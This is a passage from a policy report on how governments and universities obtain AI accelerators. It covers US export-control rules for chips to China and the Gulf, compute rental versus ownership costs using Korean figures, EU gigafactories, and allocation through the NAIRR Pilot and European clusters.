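All six Gulf monarchies belong to group D:4, one of the groups for which BIS restored the licence requirement. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia could each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. Even at 16-bit speeds, that comes to about 1.4 billion TPP for each company, compared with the Diffusion Rule's basic cap of 790 million for a whole country.

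India is not in any of the restored groups or among the five additions, so it has moved from a national cap on paper to buying without a destination licence. Singapore has moved in the opposite direction. An alliance with the US doesn't guarantee exemption, since Thailand is a treaty ally and is not exempt.

In the five countries, the exemption for American companies leaves local buyers under stricter rules. Microsoft, for example, could equip a data centre in São Paulo without this licence, but a Brazilian university or ministry there would need one unless another exception applied. The old allowance for 1,700 H100s would have covered many such purchases.

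A country that designs its own accelerator can face similar obstacles. BIS tells chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in category 3A090.a, unless certain facts about the chip or its designer show otherwise. The November rule gives designers in places that need a licence fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A Gulf state could therefore need American approval to import chips it designed from a factory in Taiwan.

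### The H200 route and priority for US buyers

The January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits, but Nvidia's Blackwell generation exceeds them. A chip must also have been on sale in the US when the rule appeared, so a new model designed for the Chinese market would not qualify.

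An exporter who wants case-by-case review has to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the US
- production for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for US users
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to US customers
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote access
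- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the US.

The first three conditions give US buyers priority. They adopt the main ideas of the GAIN Act, a proposal by Senator Jim Banks that passed the Senate in 2025 but did not become law. China can receive at most one H200 for every two that American customers have received. As American buyers move to newer chips, they will buy fewer H200s, which will also limit how many more China can buy. The conditions apply only to sales to China and Macau, so they do not put an American university ahead of a German or Indian one.

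The testing requirement also has a financial purpose. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that a chip sent directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring it into the US first, where it incurs a 25% tariff. Chips for American data centres and other domestic uses are largely exempt. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* connects this arrangement to President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that China could buy the H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

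Congress may soon make parts of this policy harder to reverse. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The most important, Banks's Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Commerce Department would also have to certify to Congress that sales of slower chips would not reduce American supply, according to *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (WBIW, 2026). Exporters currently make that promise to BIS.

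### Closing the rental route

Chinese companies could rent accelerators abroad because the export rules did not apply to providing computing power over a network. BIS issued an opinion in 2009, and reaffirmed it in 2014, that this did not count as exporting the computer, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS has now closed much of this gap by controlling the chips that go into the data centre. A supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS adds up the TPP of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips between two buildings. Recommendation systems run by retailers and social media companies are exempt.

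A cluster of 760 H100s is of little use for competing with the leading laboratories, but at 40% utilisation it could repeat the Llama 3 70B training run in eight months. The new rule will therefore not stop Chinese companies from training useful models on rented chips. It should make it much harder for them to rent tens of thousands of chips for a frontier model, provided that data centres find out who their customers really are.

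The same rule creates a continuing duty for public data centres in countries that can buy freely. If a French or Indian centre buys its accelerators without a licence and later rents spare capacity above the threshold to a Chinese company, it needs a US licence for chips it already owns. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain one. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS has made contestable claims about the legality of earlier rentals, so operators may face questions about past customers.

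### What happened to Chinese buyers

The first accelerators designed for China closely followed the export rules. Nvidia gave the H20 a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400, low enough to avoid the limits then in force, but kept its memory fast. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for it anyway, and official Nvidia exports to China paused. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed.

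Epoch AI bases this finding on sales. It estimates Nvidia's Chinese sales from the company's statements and its revenue from chips made for that market. It counts every Huawei Ascend accelerator as sold to Chinese customers. It leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Smuggling may have affected when Huawei overtook Nvidia, or even whether it did. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China illegally in 2024, and reports that tens of thousands more chips followed in 2025. A hundred thousand smuggled H100s would have the same total rated speed as about 670,000 H20s. Epoch AI doubts, however, that smuggling could close much of the gap between China and the US, which would take millions of chips.

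Huawei's lead in rated speed is good evidence that Chinese buyers changed suppliers. It is weaker evidence that they replaced the useful computing power they had lost, because the software for Chinese chips is less mature.

US permission to sell the H200 did not restore Nvidia's earlier trade with China. Days after Trump's announcement in December 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that China was "rejecting" the chip, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). In April 2026 Nvidia was still preparing to export it. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company would no longer ship licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China (Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026)). If Sacks was right, both Chinese government policy and American law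 were now limiting purchases. The fall in Nvidia's Chinese sales in 2026 therefore isn't a simple measure of the effect of US controls.

Epoch AI counts all buyers in mainland China as one group, so these figures do not show universities separately. The rules probably affect universities differently from large technology companies. A university needs fewer chips and can more easily stay below the limit for remote access, but it may struggle to provide the customer screening and physical security that an H200 licence requires. Counting universities' Nvidia purchases would not be enough to measure the effect of the rules, because universities might have switched to Huawei or rented chips abroad. Comparing the number of papers they published before and after the controls could easily mislead too, because research funding and the supply of Chinese chips changed during the same years.

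### The security case and its costs

BIS defends the controls by arguing that advanced models could help a rival state develop weapons, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation. Training such models takes a large number of accelerators, which are easier to control than software or ideas. Supporters can point out that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen. It would have fallen somewhat even without controls, because American companies were buying so many chips. But Nvidia had customers in China who wanted its best products and could not legally buy them, so the controls very likely account for part of the gap.

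Critics reply that a customer who can't buy from Nvidia will pay for the development of a competitor. Every Chinese company that adapts its software to Huawei's chips makes those chips easier for the next one to use. The Trump administration partly accepted this argument when it opened the H200 route. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) similarly opposes putting chip controls in the defence bill because he expects them to harm the American chip industry.

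Nvidia's accounts show little immediate harm. Wraight (2026) reports in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* that quarterly revenue rose 103% and that the company forecast further growth without counting any sales to China. That is to be expected during a shortage, when Nvidia can sell other buyers the chips that China doesn't get. The critics are worried about a later period, when supply has caught up and Huawei may have a large home market and better software. Huawei's rise in China gives that worry some support, but Huawei might have grown almost as fast anyway, because the Chinese government wants domestic chips.

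For governments outside this rivalry, the more pressing problem is uncertainty. BIS filed its November rule for public inspection on the 16th and put it into force on the 19th, with a 30-day allowance for certain shipments already in transit. It invited comments until January 2027, two months after the licence requirement began. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore's government was reviewing the new requirement only after its announcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, and BIS has said that if governments tolerate evasion, it may respond with import restrictions or tighter export rules.

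A ministry planning a data centre over three years cannot know which export-control group its country will be in when the chips are due. Poland would have had a national cap on chips under the American rule of January 2025, but four months later it had none. A ministry can reduce the risk from such changes by taking delivery early, keeping Chinese investors out of the data centre's ownership and recording who uses the machines, but it can't remove the risk while it depends on chips that fall under American law.

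## How governments obtain accelerators

A government with the money and permission to buy accelerators still has to decide whether to own them. It can buy a supercomputer, pay a cloud company for computing time, share the cost of a data centre with investors, or accept capacity from a supplier or foreign partner. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) loosely defines public compute as any scheme that uses government funds to give particular groups access to computing resources. This definition covers both a state-owned machine and a voucher for a commercial cloud, which give a government very different degrees of control.

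### Owner, operator and length of use

A government's access depends on who owns the chips, who runs them and how long it can count on using them. The owner decides when to sell or replace the chips, and bears the loss in value as they age. The operator schedules the work, repairs faults and handles the users' data. The length of guaranteed access limits what users can plan, so a team with chips for six months can train one model but can't commit to training its successor.

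Governments don't always separate computing power they own from computing power they allocate. The UK's AI action plan, as Chatham House describes it, has three tiers: computing power that is publicly owned or allocated, private capacity located in the UK, and capacity abroad obtained through partners. A machine that the state owns for five years and a block of chips that it allocates for six months could both fall into the top tier.

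The four routes usually work out as follows:

| Route | Owner | Operator | Guaranteed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a public supercomputer | State or public research body | Public computing centre or university | Until the machine closes, often about five years |
| Renting or subsidising private capacity | Usually a cloud company | Cloud company | Length of the contract or grant |
| Co-investing with companies | Consortium of investors | Usually a company | Whatever share the agreement reserves |
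| Receiving capacity from a vendor or partner | Vendor, partner or recipient | Often the vendor | As long as the partnership lasts |

Real programmes can cross these lines. South Korea, for example, has paid for thousands of chips that private cloud companies install and run.

### What governments have announced

The Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the broadest count of such programmes. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* covers 185 projects, with data to June 2026. To qualify, a project needs government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data.

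Infrastructure projects, which include data centres, supercomputers and schemes that pay for access, make up 59% of the total (about 109 projects). Another 32% develop or adapt models, and 9% build datasets. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

Disclosed spending is much more concentrated in a few countries than the projects are. Ten countries account for about 90% of it, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

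CNAS warns that these totals combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents often don't distinguish between them. For example, the index lists a budget of $97.1 million for 1HealthAI, a planned Spanish computing centre for health research, but no type or number of accelerators. The spending figures are therefore a good guide to which governments have made large promises, but they don't reliably show how many chips their researchers can use today.

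### Buying a public supercomputer

A public purchase usually begins with a business case, in which a ministry or research funder estimates the cost, risks and benefits. Once the government has approved the money, the funder chooses a host with enough electricity and cooling and invites companies to bid to supply the machine. The winner installs and tests it, and a few early users try it before the host opens it to general applications.

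The UK's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, went from funding announcement to full service fairly quickly, in 20 months. The government announced £225 million for it in November 2023, or about £41,000 per chip. It was still under construction in July 2024 and was running with about 5,448 Nvidia chips by July 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge with about 1,024 Intel chips, form the UK's AI Research Resource. Scientists, public bodies, start-ups and other small firms can use it free of charge, according to a second ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament.

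Dawn opened in stages, with around 400 chips available to early users in July 2024. Opening a cluster in stages is a sensible way to shorten the wait, since users can run small jobs on one part while engineers test the rest.

Neither machine had grown by April 2026, although worldwide quarterly sales of AI computing power had probably doubled in those nine months. British researchers have a fixed stock of chips until new machines arrive. The government plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030 and to spend up to £2 billion on public compute in that period.

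Most European countries share the cost of their largest supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body funded by the EU and its participating states. It has bought twelve, according to EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers*. The fastest, JUPITER, is at the Jülich research centre in Germany, whose supercomputing staff run it. EuroHPC gives JUPITER's sustained speed as one exaFLOP per second in 64-bit arithmetic. JUPITER ranked fifth in the TOP500, the main world ranking of supercomputers, in November 2026. EuroHPC expects a second machine of this class, Alice Recoque, in 2027, according to its *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

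Public purchases can also be slow. ARCHER2, the UK's national machine for scientific simulation, opened in 2021 as the world's 22nd fastest computer, after an 18-month delay because its new hardware and software needed more testing than planned. Government reviews in 2021 and 2023 called for a plan to replace the country's existing supercomputers, but the responsible department and its funding agency, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), did not publish one until July 2025. In March 2026 the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, concluded in *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* that both had acted too slowly. ARCHER2 was due to close in November 2026, and its successor will start in December 2027 at the earliest, leaving a gap of at least 13 months. UKRI hopes to limit the damage by funding some smaller machines. The successor may cost up to £750 million to build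 and run for five years.

The auditors' findings probably apply to purchases of accelerators too, although ARCHER2 is not an AI cluster. For other research facilities, UKRI set budgets before anyone could know the costs, and some business cases seriously underestimated the difficulty of the work. Between November 2023 and July 2025, UKRI refused to let projects in its main infrastructure fund bring spending forward, even though it knew that other projects were running late. The fund underspent by £81 million, or 18%. Under such a rule, a buyer could not take accelerators that became available a year early.

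The UK Treasury has approved at least £287 million over ten years for the National Quantum Computing Centre. But the National Audit Office counts the centre as one of only two programmes under the same department with a budget beyond the current spending period. Most British public buyers therefore can't commit to the multi-year contracts that chip suppliers now favour.

### Renting or subsidising private capacity

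Governments can pay for private computing capacity by subsidising either users or suppliers. India's national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, gives users vouchers for commercial computing. Canada's strategy combines an AI Compute Access Fund, which also supports users, with new public supercomputers. Japan's economy ministry (METI) instead subsidises cloud companies that install accelerators.

Vouchers are quick to set up, because the data centres already exist, and they let a start-up choose the provider that suits it. They work less well when cloud companies can't get more chips, because subsidised customers then compete with everyone else for the same supply, and part of the subsidy goes into higher prices. Davies and Vipra see a similar danger, that such schemes will subsidise the companies that already dominate the market. Paying suppliers to install chips they would not otherwise have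 bought avoids some of this problem, but the government then has to make sure it gets enough of the capacity in return.

South Korea has one of the best-documented programmes of this kind. In 2025 the government committed about 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion, at an assumed rate of 1,450 won to the dollar) and selected three domestic cloud companies. They bought and installed 13,136 GPUs and reserved most of them for government use. The figures come from 한 (2026), in *[독파모 2차 발표] '국가대표 AI' 3파전 돌입…정예팀에 B200 3천장 푼다*:

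| Company | Chips installed | For government use | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud | 7,656 B200 | 6,120 | 80% |
| Kakao | 2,424 B200 | 2,040 | 84% |
| Naver Cloud | 3,056 H200 | 2,296 | 75% |
| Total | 13,136 | 10,456 | 80% |

Companies, universities and research institutes were the first users. In August 2026 the science ministry assigned 3,000 of the B200s to the three teams still in its contest to build a national language model: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. That is 37% of the B200s reserved for government use, so the contest will probably leave less capacity for other researchers, at least until the next batch of chips arrives.

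The ministry chose suppliers for that batch in June 2026. Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group are to install 9,704 newer GPUs for 2.08 trillion won: 2,016 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation and 7,688 B300s. The government will have the use of 6,376 of them, or 66%. It is spending about 40% more than in 2025 for 39% fewer reserved chips, but the new chips are faster, so computing power will fall by less, if at all. The ministry also attributed the higher spending to memory and storage prices, according to 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*.

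### What a Korean GPU-hour costs

In August 2026, the Korean government announced the new chip allocations and valued them at about 40 billion won a team for six months. 한 gives the number of chips as 1,000 B200s for each of the three teams, or 3,000 in total. Some accounts of the announcement can be read as promising 1,000 chips to all three teams together, which would make each chip three times as expensive.

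Upstage's partner Lablup, which manages its training cluster, told ZDNet Korea in October 2026 that Upstage had gone from 60 training servers to 120, with seven more as spares. B200 servers usually hold eight GPUs, so 127 of them would contain 1,016.

The hourly price then follows:

- Six months is about 4,380 hours, so 1,000 chips provide 4.38 million GPU-hours.
- 40 billion won ÷ 4.38 million GPU-hours ≈ 9,100 won per GPU-hour, or about $6.30.

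This figure is an estimate, because the government is supplying chips from its own programme. In 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, the official responsible said it assumed a six-month rental. It is still a useful benchmark, because the ministry should know what Korean cloud companies charge.

The price also assumes that a team uses every chip for every hour. A fault in one server can stop the whole training run and leave all the other chips idle. Lablup says resuming after a failure now takes 20–30 minutes, because software automatically swaps in a spare server. At 9,100 won per GPU-hour, a half-hour stop on 1,000 chips wastes about 4.6 million won, or a little over $3,000.

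For comparison, the 2025 programme gives a rough purchase price. Dividing 1.46 trillion won by all 13,136 chips gives 111 million won each, or 140 million if only the 10,456 chips for government use are counted. The higher figure is probably fairer to the taxpayer, who does not get to use the rest, although the companies may be keeping those in return for running the government's chips.

Renting one chip for six months costs 40 million won, so rent exceeds the purchase price after 17 to 21 months. An owner must also pay for electricity, repairs and staff. If these cost 15% of the purchase price each year, and the 2025 budget does not already include them, rent exceeds the total cost of owning after 21 to 28 months. That would take longer if a B200 cost more than the average price, which includes older H200s.

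Renting is clearly cheaper for a single national model. A team that needs 1,000 chips for six months would pay 40 billion won to rent them or 111–140 billion to buy them, and if it bought them, it would then need another use for them. Buying looks better for a research service that keeps its machines busy for three years or more, provided rental prices don't fall much.

### Co-investing with companies

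A government that wants far more chips than its budget allows can try to attract private money. The EU's planned AI gigafactories are the largest such attempt. On 30 July 2026, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven sites, each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, reports that each site would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre now running in the EU.

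In the EU, companies form consortia and bid for public support to build AI gigafactories. The EU and the member states would together contribute about €10 billion across all the sites, and private investors about €20 billion. The winners build the sites, which the Commission wants operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Intended users include developers of the most advanced AI models. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* notes that the EU raised the number of sites to seven after strong interest in an earlier round.

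Only about €1 billion of the money had been committed when bidding opened, according to Stan. The €30 billion budget also looks small for seven sites of 100,000 chips each. It allows about €43,000 per chip, including buildings, power supply and networks. Isambard-AI's chips cost slightly more than that, but they belong to a much older generation. South Korea's 2026 order works out at 214 million won per chip, about three times the European figure.

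Seven full-sized sites with the newest chips seem unlikely at this price, although the EU might get a discount for a very large order, and the Korean budget may include costs that the European one excludes. The EU will probably have to accept fewer sites or older chips, or find more private money.

The timetable is also ambitious. Isambard-AI took 20 months from funding to full service, and each gigafactory would have at least 18 times as many chips. The consortia will be ordering chips at a time when Nvidia, AMD and the hyperscalers have reserved chip substrates through 2028. The sites may well open in stages, as Dawn did.

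Private investors are supposed to provide two-thirds of the money, and they will expect paying customers. The public return depends on how much capacity the contracts reserve for researchers and small firms, at what price and for how many years. If these users got a third of the capacity, matching the public share of the funding, they would have more than 230,000 chips. If they could only rent at commercial rates, the subsidy would help build European data centres without guaranteeing researchers any time on them.

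The EU's record is a reason to settle these terms before construction. Heise's *EU Court of Auditors* reports that auditors criticised the EU's earlier efforts to promote AI investment for outdated and vague targets, poor coordination and weak monitoring. Their audit appeared in 2024 and doesn't cover the gigafactories, but a target of "at least 100,000 chips" would be similarly vague if nobody specified which chips, and who could use them.

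### Receiving capacity from vendors or partners

Some governments get most of their capacity through a foreign technology company or a foreign grant. The government chooses a partner, agrees with it on who may use the machines, and provides a site or an existing data centre. The partner supplies the equipment, expertise or money. This can be the quickest route for a country with little experience of running large clusters.

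Abu Dhabi's government cloud is one of the largest examples. The US company Oracle runs it with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, on infrastructure linked to the Emirati company G42. It serves government bodies and regulated industries, whose data must stay in the country. CNAS lists the cloud as operational, with a budget of $3.54 billion.

Dividing that budget by 4,000 chips gives $885,000 each, more than ten times the price in South Korea's 2025 programme. Abu Dhabi has almost certainly not paid that much for accelerators. The sum probably also covers years of cloud services, software and consultancy, and any chips beyond the stated minimum. An estimate of Abu Dhabi's stock of chips based on the CNAS spending totals would therefore be far off.

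Hosting a foreign company's data centre gives a government much weaker access. The UAE is also due to host a one-gigawatt cluster that Chatham House describes as the first international site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Emirati researchers will be able to use it only as far as the agreements allow. A foreign operator can also expose users' data to foreign law, which a Canadian government paper from November 2025 described as a risk to the country's data sovereignty.

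Grant-funded machines are usually much smaller, but the recipient may control them. The University of Cape Town is setting up a cluster for African researchers with an infrastructure grant of 71 million rand (about $4.2 million). It aims for about 100 users in the first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the third. The university will host the machines itself, so it won't depend on a cloud provider for access. It is likely to have difficulty paying for electricity, staff and eventually new chips once the grant has run out.

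### Do owned machines age too quickly?

Critics of public purchases argue that a government will own outdated chips within a few years, while a customer who rents can move to newer ones. The National Audit Office found, for example, that ARCHER2 had become less able to support world-leading research because its performance had declined relative to other supercomputers.

Chips don't slow down as they age, so a group that fine-tunes small models on Isambard-AI will not find its work any slower in 2028. Age matters more to a team trying to keep up with the leading AI companies, whose machines are improving, and to whoever pays the electricity bill, because newer chips do more work for the same power. JUPITER's fifth place in late 2026 also suggests that a large enough public machine need not fall behind immediately.

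For a government comparing costs, the important question is how rental prices will change. The Korean figures give the following totals for three years' use of one B200, with running costs again assumed to be 15% of the purchase price a year:

| Option | Cost over three years (million won) |
|---|---|
| Buy and run | 161–203 |
| Rent at a constant price | 240 |
| Rent, with the price falling 30% a year | 175 |
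| Rent, with the price rising 20% a year | 291 |

If rental prices fall quickly, as they would if new chips became plentiful, renting costs about the same as owning and avoids the risk of being left with old hardware. If rental prices stay level or rise, owning is cheaper, and the owner still has a usable chip at the end. Renting makes more sense when chips would otherwise sit idle. A government that needs its chips for only two-thirds of the period, and can stop renting them for the rest, would spend 160 million won if the rental price stayed constant.

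Counting on falling prices would have been risky in 2026, because memory was scarce and South Korea was paying more per chip than the year before. A long fixed-price contract would protect a public body renting chips against price increases, but it would also tie that body to ageing chips, just as buying them would.

Those who rent chips can lose access altogether, as many Chinese companies renting abroad did under the US rule of November 2026. Allocations can also end for domestic reasons. Motif Technologies had 768 B200s for one stage of the Korean contest, but lost its place in August. The ministry had not yet decided how to divide its newest chips in 2027, so even the remaining teams could not be certain of having any after the current stage.

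Owning a machine protects researchers from a supplier's price increases, but only while the state pays to run and replace it. ARCHER2 was a public machine, yet its users still faced at least 13 months without a full replacement. A government that needs chips mainly for steady research use should probably own them and start buying the next machine soon after the current one opens. Renting makes more sense for a single large training run, with the price and end date fixed before the run begins.

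## How universities obtain accelerators

Most academic users pay nothing to use a government-funded public machine, so its operator can't ration the chips by price. Instead, the operator asks researchers for proposals, awards a fixed number of GPU-hours to the successful ones, and makes everyone queue.

Many universities also run their own clusters or share one with their neighbours, and companies hand out credits. *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access to advanced AI, covers ten access programmes, six of them run by OpenAI or Anthropic. Credits for a company's finished model let a researcher test that model, but they don't provide chips for training another one.

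### From proposal to end date

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot has a fairly typical procedure. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, launched it in January 2024 to give researchers and teachers free use of public computers and donated commercial services. Dahan, Michael and colleagues explain the application process in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (2026). Including the queue that almost every shared cluster has, the steps are:

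1. The organisers publish a call with the available machines and the conditions. The project must involve AI, and everyone on it must work from the US.
2. The researcher writes a proposal of up to three pages, with an estimate of the GPU-hours needed.
3. At least two reviewers assess the method, the team's experience and the estimate. Reviews take place about once a month.
4. A committee with members from every computing provider matches successful projects to machines. It may reduce the number of hours.
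5. The researcher submits jobs to the machine, and scheduling software holds each job until enough chips are free.
6. The project ends within 12 months, and the team makes its results public.

NAIRR applicants get a decision within three months and then need one to three weeks to get set up. The wait has probably grown with demand, since Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* promised applicants in 2024 a decision by the end of the month. A doctoral student with a conference deadline in four months can't rely on a full grant, but NAIRR also offers small start-up grants, which take two weeks to review and last up to three months.

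Many proposals fail because their calculations don't justify the computing time they request. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, discuss a request for 18,000 hours on servers with four Nvidia A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants justified it with earlier experiments that add up to about 5,600 GPU-hours at most. Granting the request would have taken up all 48 A100s that NAIRR lists for that machine for two months. A proposal that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent bases its request on a measured 500 A100-hours per training run and the number of runs each task needs.

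Reviewers also want evidence that the team has worked at a similar scale before. This keeps beginners' mistakes from wasting time on scarce chips, but groups that have had only small grants find it hard to get their first large one. The start-up grants help somewhat, because a team can use one to collect the measurements it needs for a larger request.

Some centres cap small grants. UCAR, a university consortium for atmospheric research, allows up to 1,500 GPU-hours on its Derecho machine for exploratory projects without outside funding and 2,500 for small projects with an NSF award. A panel that meets twice a year reviews larger requests. NSF's ACCESS programme, which allocates time on research computers in all fields, now also reviews requests for its largest grants twice a year. According to ACCESS's *Prepare Requests*, researchers who applied by 31 January 2026 could start on 1 April,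 while those who missed the deadline had to wait for a new round in June.

### Why a thousand GPU-hours is not a thousand GPUs

A grant of 1,000 GPU-hours could mean one chip for six weeks, four chips for ten days or 1,000 chips for one hour. The chips could perform the same total number of operations in each case, but the kinds of jobs they could run would differ.

One reason is memory. A model in training has to fit into the memory of the chips that are working on it at that moment, and unused hours next month do not help. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, estimated how long it would take to pretrain Pythia-6.9B, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, on different numbers of H100s. The last column multiplies their times by the number of chips:

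| H100s used at once | Training time (days) | Total (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not feasible | – |
| 2 | 220 | 440 |
| 4 | 69 | 276 |
| 8 | 32 | 256 |

With only two chips, the software has to save memory in ways that take extra time, such as moving data to and from the server's slower main memory. A grant of 300 GPU-days would therefore be enough for a team that could use four or eight chips together, but a team with two would run out well before finishing.

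Researchers who need several chips at once also wait longer. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) covers ten days of activity on a university cluster with 319 A100s in autumn 2024. The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that needed one chip and two days for jobs that needed several. About 95% of the 7,399 jobs asked for a single chip. Researchers may be adapting their projects to avoid the longer wait, though the authors point out that splitting work across chips is also difficult.

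Many projects do better with a few chips for several days than with many chips for an hour. A researcher with four chips for ten days can test an idea, study the result and then change the experiment. With 1,000 chips for an hour, which is about the same amount of computing, the researcher would have one attempt, and a bug in the first ten minutes could waste the whole grant.

### The US national programmes

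*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026) reports that the NAIRR Pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in its first two and a half years. NSF counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners.

Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, put NAIRR's capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or roughly 5,000 H100s. This implies 754 trillion FLOP per second per chip, though they do not give the number format. At the H100's rated 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the same capacity equals about 3,800 chips.

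Even that estimate may overstate what researchers can use. The January 2026 list from Dahan and colleagues has 1,360 H100-class chips at five federally supported sites, plus roughly 900 A100s, each about a third as fast. Together they equal about 1,600 H100s. The rest of the estimate presumably comes from companies and other public machines. Some of those public machines also serve ACCESS users.

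The largest block on the list is the 608 Grace Hopper chips in Vista, a machine in Texas. If each chip performs like an H100 and runs at 40% utilisation, Vista would need about ten months to repeat the Llama 3 70B training run, and nobody else could use it during that time. NAIRR can support hundreds of modest projects, but the machines on this list are poorly suited to training one large model.

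A rough calculation gives a similar result. If the 900 teams arrived at a steady rate and each stayed for a full year, about 360 would have been active at any time. Split equally, 5,000 H100s would have given each active team about 14 chips, and the 1,600 H100-equivalents would have given each four or five.

Donated capacity can also become unavailable. Voltage Park, a cloud company, pledged one million H100-hours (equivalent to running 114 chips for a year), according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). But Dahan and colleagues list the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", as Michael and Middelkoop did four months earlier.

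The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and NSF is now turning it into a permanent programme, according to GovExec (2026). In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two centers will coordinate the providers, build a single national portal, and train and support users.

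The award should make NAIRR easier to use but won't expand it. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that the money may not be used to buy infrastructure. Congress had not authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF invited bids for the centre, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. New chips will have to come from other budgets or from donors. The NSF award behind ACCESS ends in 2027.

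Leading research universities account for most use of the national machines. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at "R1" universities, the most research-intensive US group, made up 71% of users and used about three-quarters of the computing time. The data predate NAIRR, so they cannot show whether it has widened access.

Some concentration is to be expected, since R1 universities do much of the country's research. The two percentages are also close, so the average R1 user took only about a fifth more computing time than the average user elsewhere. The main difference is how many people use the machines, and larger grants for smaller universities would do little to change that. Help with writing proposals might do more, since Allen and Taufer argue that researchers with heavy teaching loads and little administrative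 support struggle to find time to apply.

### Access in Europe

Researchers in Europe can apply for time on the supercomputers that EuroHPC has bought with its member states. Nagar and Eaves explain that access is free for universities, research institutes and public bodies, and that companies can take part if they publish their results. EuroHPC has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021–2027 and depends less than NAIRR on donations from companies, but applicants still have to wait.

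Many European researchers start with a machine closer to home. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identified 87 academic clusters in the country and compared their rules:

| Condition for access | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Application tied to a research project | 49 |
| Proposal with peer review | 12 |
| Open only to specific research groups | 10 |
| Simple request | 9 |

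A student who wants to train a small model for a thesis may not belong to a research project, and so could be unable to use most of these clusters. The count includes many machines built mainly from ordinary processors, so it indicates how German universities ration computing in general rather than how many accelerators they have.

### University clusters and consortia

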